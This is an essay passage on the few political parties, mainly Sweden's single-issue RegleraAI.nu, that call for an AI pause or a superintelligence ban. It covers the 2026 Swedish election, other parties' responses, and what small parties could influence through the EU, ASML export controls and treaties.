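Very few parties outside the United States are known to have called for an AI pause or a ban on superintelligence, and the two clearest examples are Swedish.

RegleraAI.nu describes itself as a single-issue party. Its founder, Axel Wennström, works on AI safety in San Francisco. Its other leaders are Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer. They want an international agreement that bans superintelligence and pauses the development of more capable systems, while existing ones stay in use. They also want a Swedish AI safety institute.

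The party asked volunteers to help distribute ballot papers before the election of September 13, 2026. No party of that name was among those that won at least 1,000 votes. According to Valmyndigheten's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026), all the parties outside parliament together won 1.58 percent of the vote. The party would not have won a seat under the Dutch rules either. Its website reports about 130,000 signatures worldwide on the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and one Dutch seat takes more than half that many votes from the Netherlands alone.

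A week before the election, Swedish Radio asked representatives of the eight parties in parliament to raise a hand if they thought a pause on the most powerful AI systems was a good idea. Only Anton Bylin of the Greens did (Heath 2026, *Då är loppet redan kört*), while those who didn't included the representatives of the Left Party and the populist Sweden Democrats. Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party argued that the United States and China would continue regardless, so a pause would leave development to those who don't follow the rules. Erik Slottner, the Christian Democratic minister responsible for digital policy, didn't share the fear of extinction within the next four years. If that fear was right, he said, "the race is already run", and it would be naive to think a Swedish minister could influence Beijing.

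Raising a hand is a much weaker commitment than a manifesto pledge, and the Greens' written proposals were milder. The motion *För en säker och hållbar AI*, by Ali Elmi and other Green members, called for independent safety reviews of the most powerful systems and an emergency off-switch. The Greens won 22 seats, four more than before, and the opposition parties together had 176 seats to the right's 173. But the opposition parties couldn't agree on a government, and on November 30 parliament re-elected the conservative prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, leaving the Greens, the only parliamentary party that had shown sympathy for a pause, in opposition.

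In Meguid's terms, the other parties mostly dismissed the issue. In June, Maja Fjaestad, who co-wrote a report on power over AI, said that nobody was treating AI as the political issue it was (Säfvelin 2026, *Politiken måste intressera sig för AI*). Days before the vote, Arpi (2026) complained in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* that Swedish politicians wanted to accelerate while AI companies were asking for brakes, and that the election debate soon turned into an argument about conditions for business. Timing also hurt, because Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared the day before the election, when more than half of voters had probably already cast their ballots.

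PauseAI's Swedish branch has since taken a different approach from the single-issue party. On December 4, Hådén's *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (2026) called for cooperation between the political blocs and announced demonstrations for the next day.

Elsewhere the support comes from individual politicians. PauseAI Australia says that its volunteers' emails and a question at a public meeting led five politicians to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and that Senator David Pocock, an independent, publicly agreed to sign it. ControlAI's list of British parliamentarians had grown to 125 by spring 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. At a conference in the European Parliament, a member told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. If a party favoring AI restraint took even 2 percent of the vote from hers,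 that might lead her to act sooner than another meeting would.

### What a seat could influence

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of Dutch or Swedish law. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but Britain's voting system disadvantages small parties nearly as much as America's does.

European Union law applies to foreign companies that want European customers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a dangerous general-purpose model or have it taken off the European market, but it can't stop a Californian company from training one. A member of the European Parliament can amend laws and question commissioners, and small parties usually join a larger group to get useful committee work. But only the Commission can formally propose a law, and each member has one of about 720 votes.

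The Netherlands has unusual influence because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides which machines ASML may export, and it has never let the best ones go to China. In principle, it could slow the growth of computing power by limiting sales everywhere. That would hurt the country's most valuable company and infuriate the US government, and chipmakers would still have the machines they had already bought. Parliament can pass motions asking ministers to limit sales, but the motions aren't binding. A small party would have more success demanding that ASML's customers report where their chips end up, which a pause would require anyway.

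Small countries can also sponsor treaties, which is roughly what RegleraAI.nu wants Sweden to do. Canada, Norway and Austria were among the leaders of the campaign that produced the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still made the weapon less acceptable. An AI pause without the United States and China would achieve much less, because they are building frontier AI. A small government could still, without anyone's permission, have its own scientists work out how inspectors would check a training run, so that a draft existed if those two countries ever wanted one. A party with a handful of seats could plausibly ask for the money in a budget negotiation.
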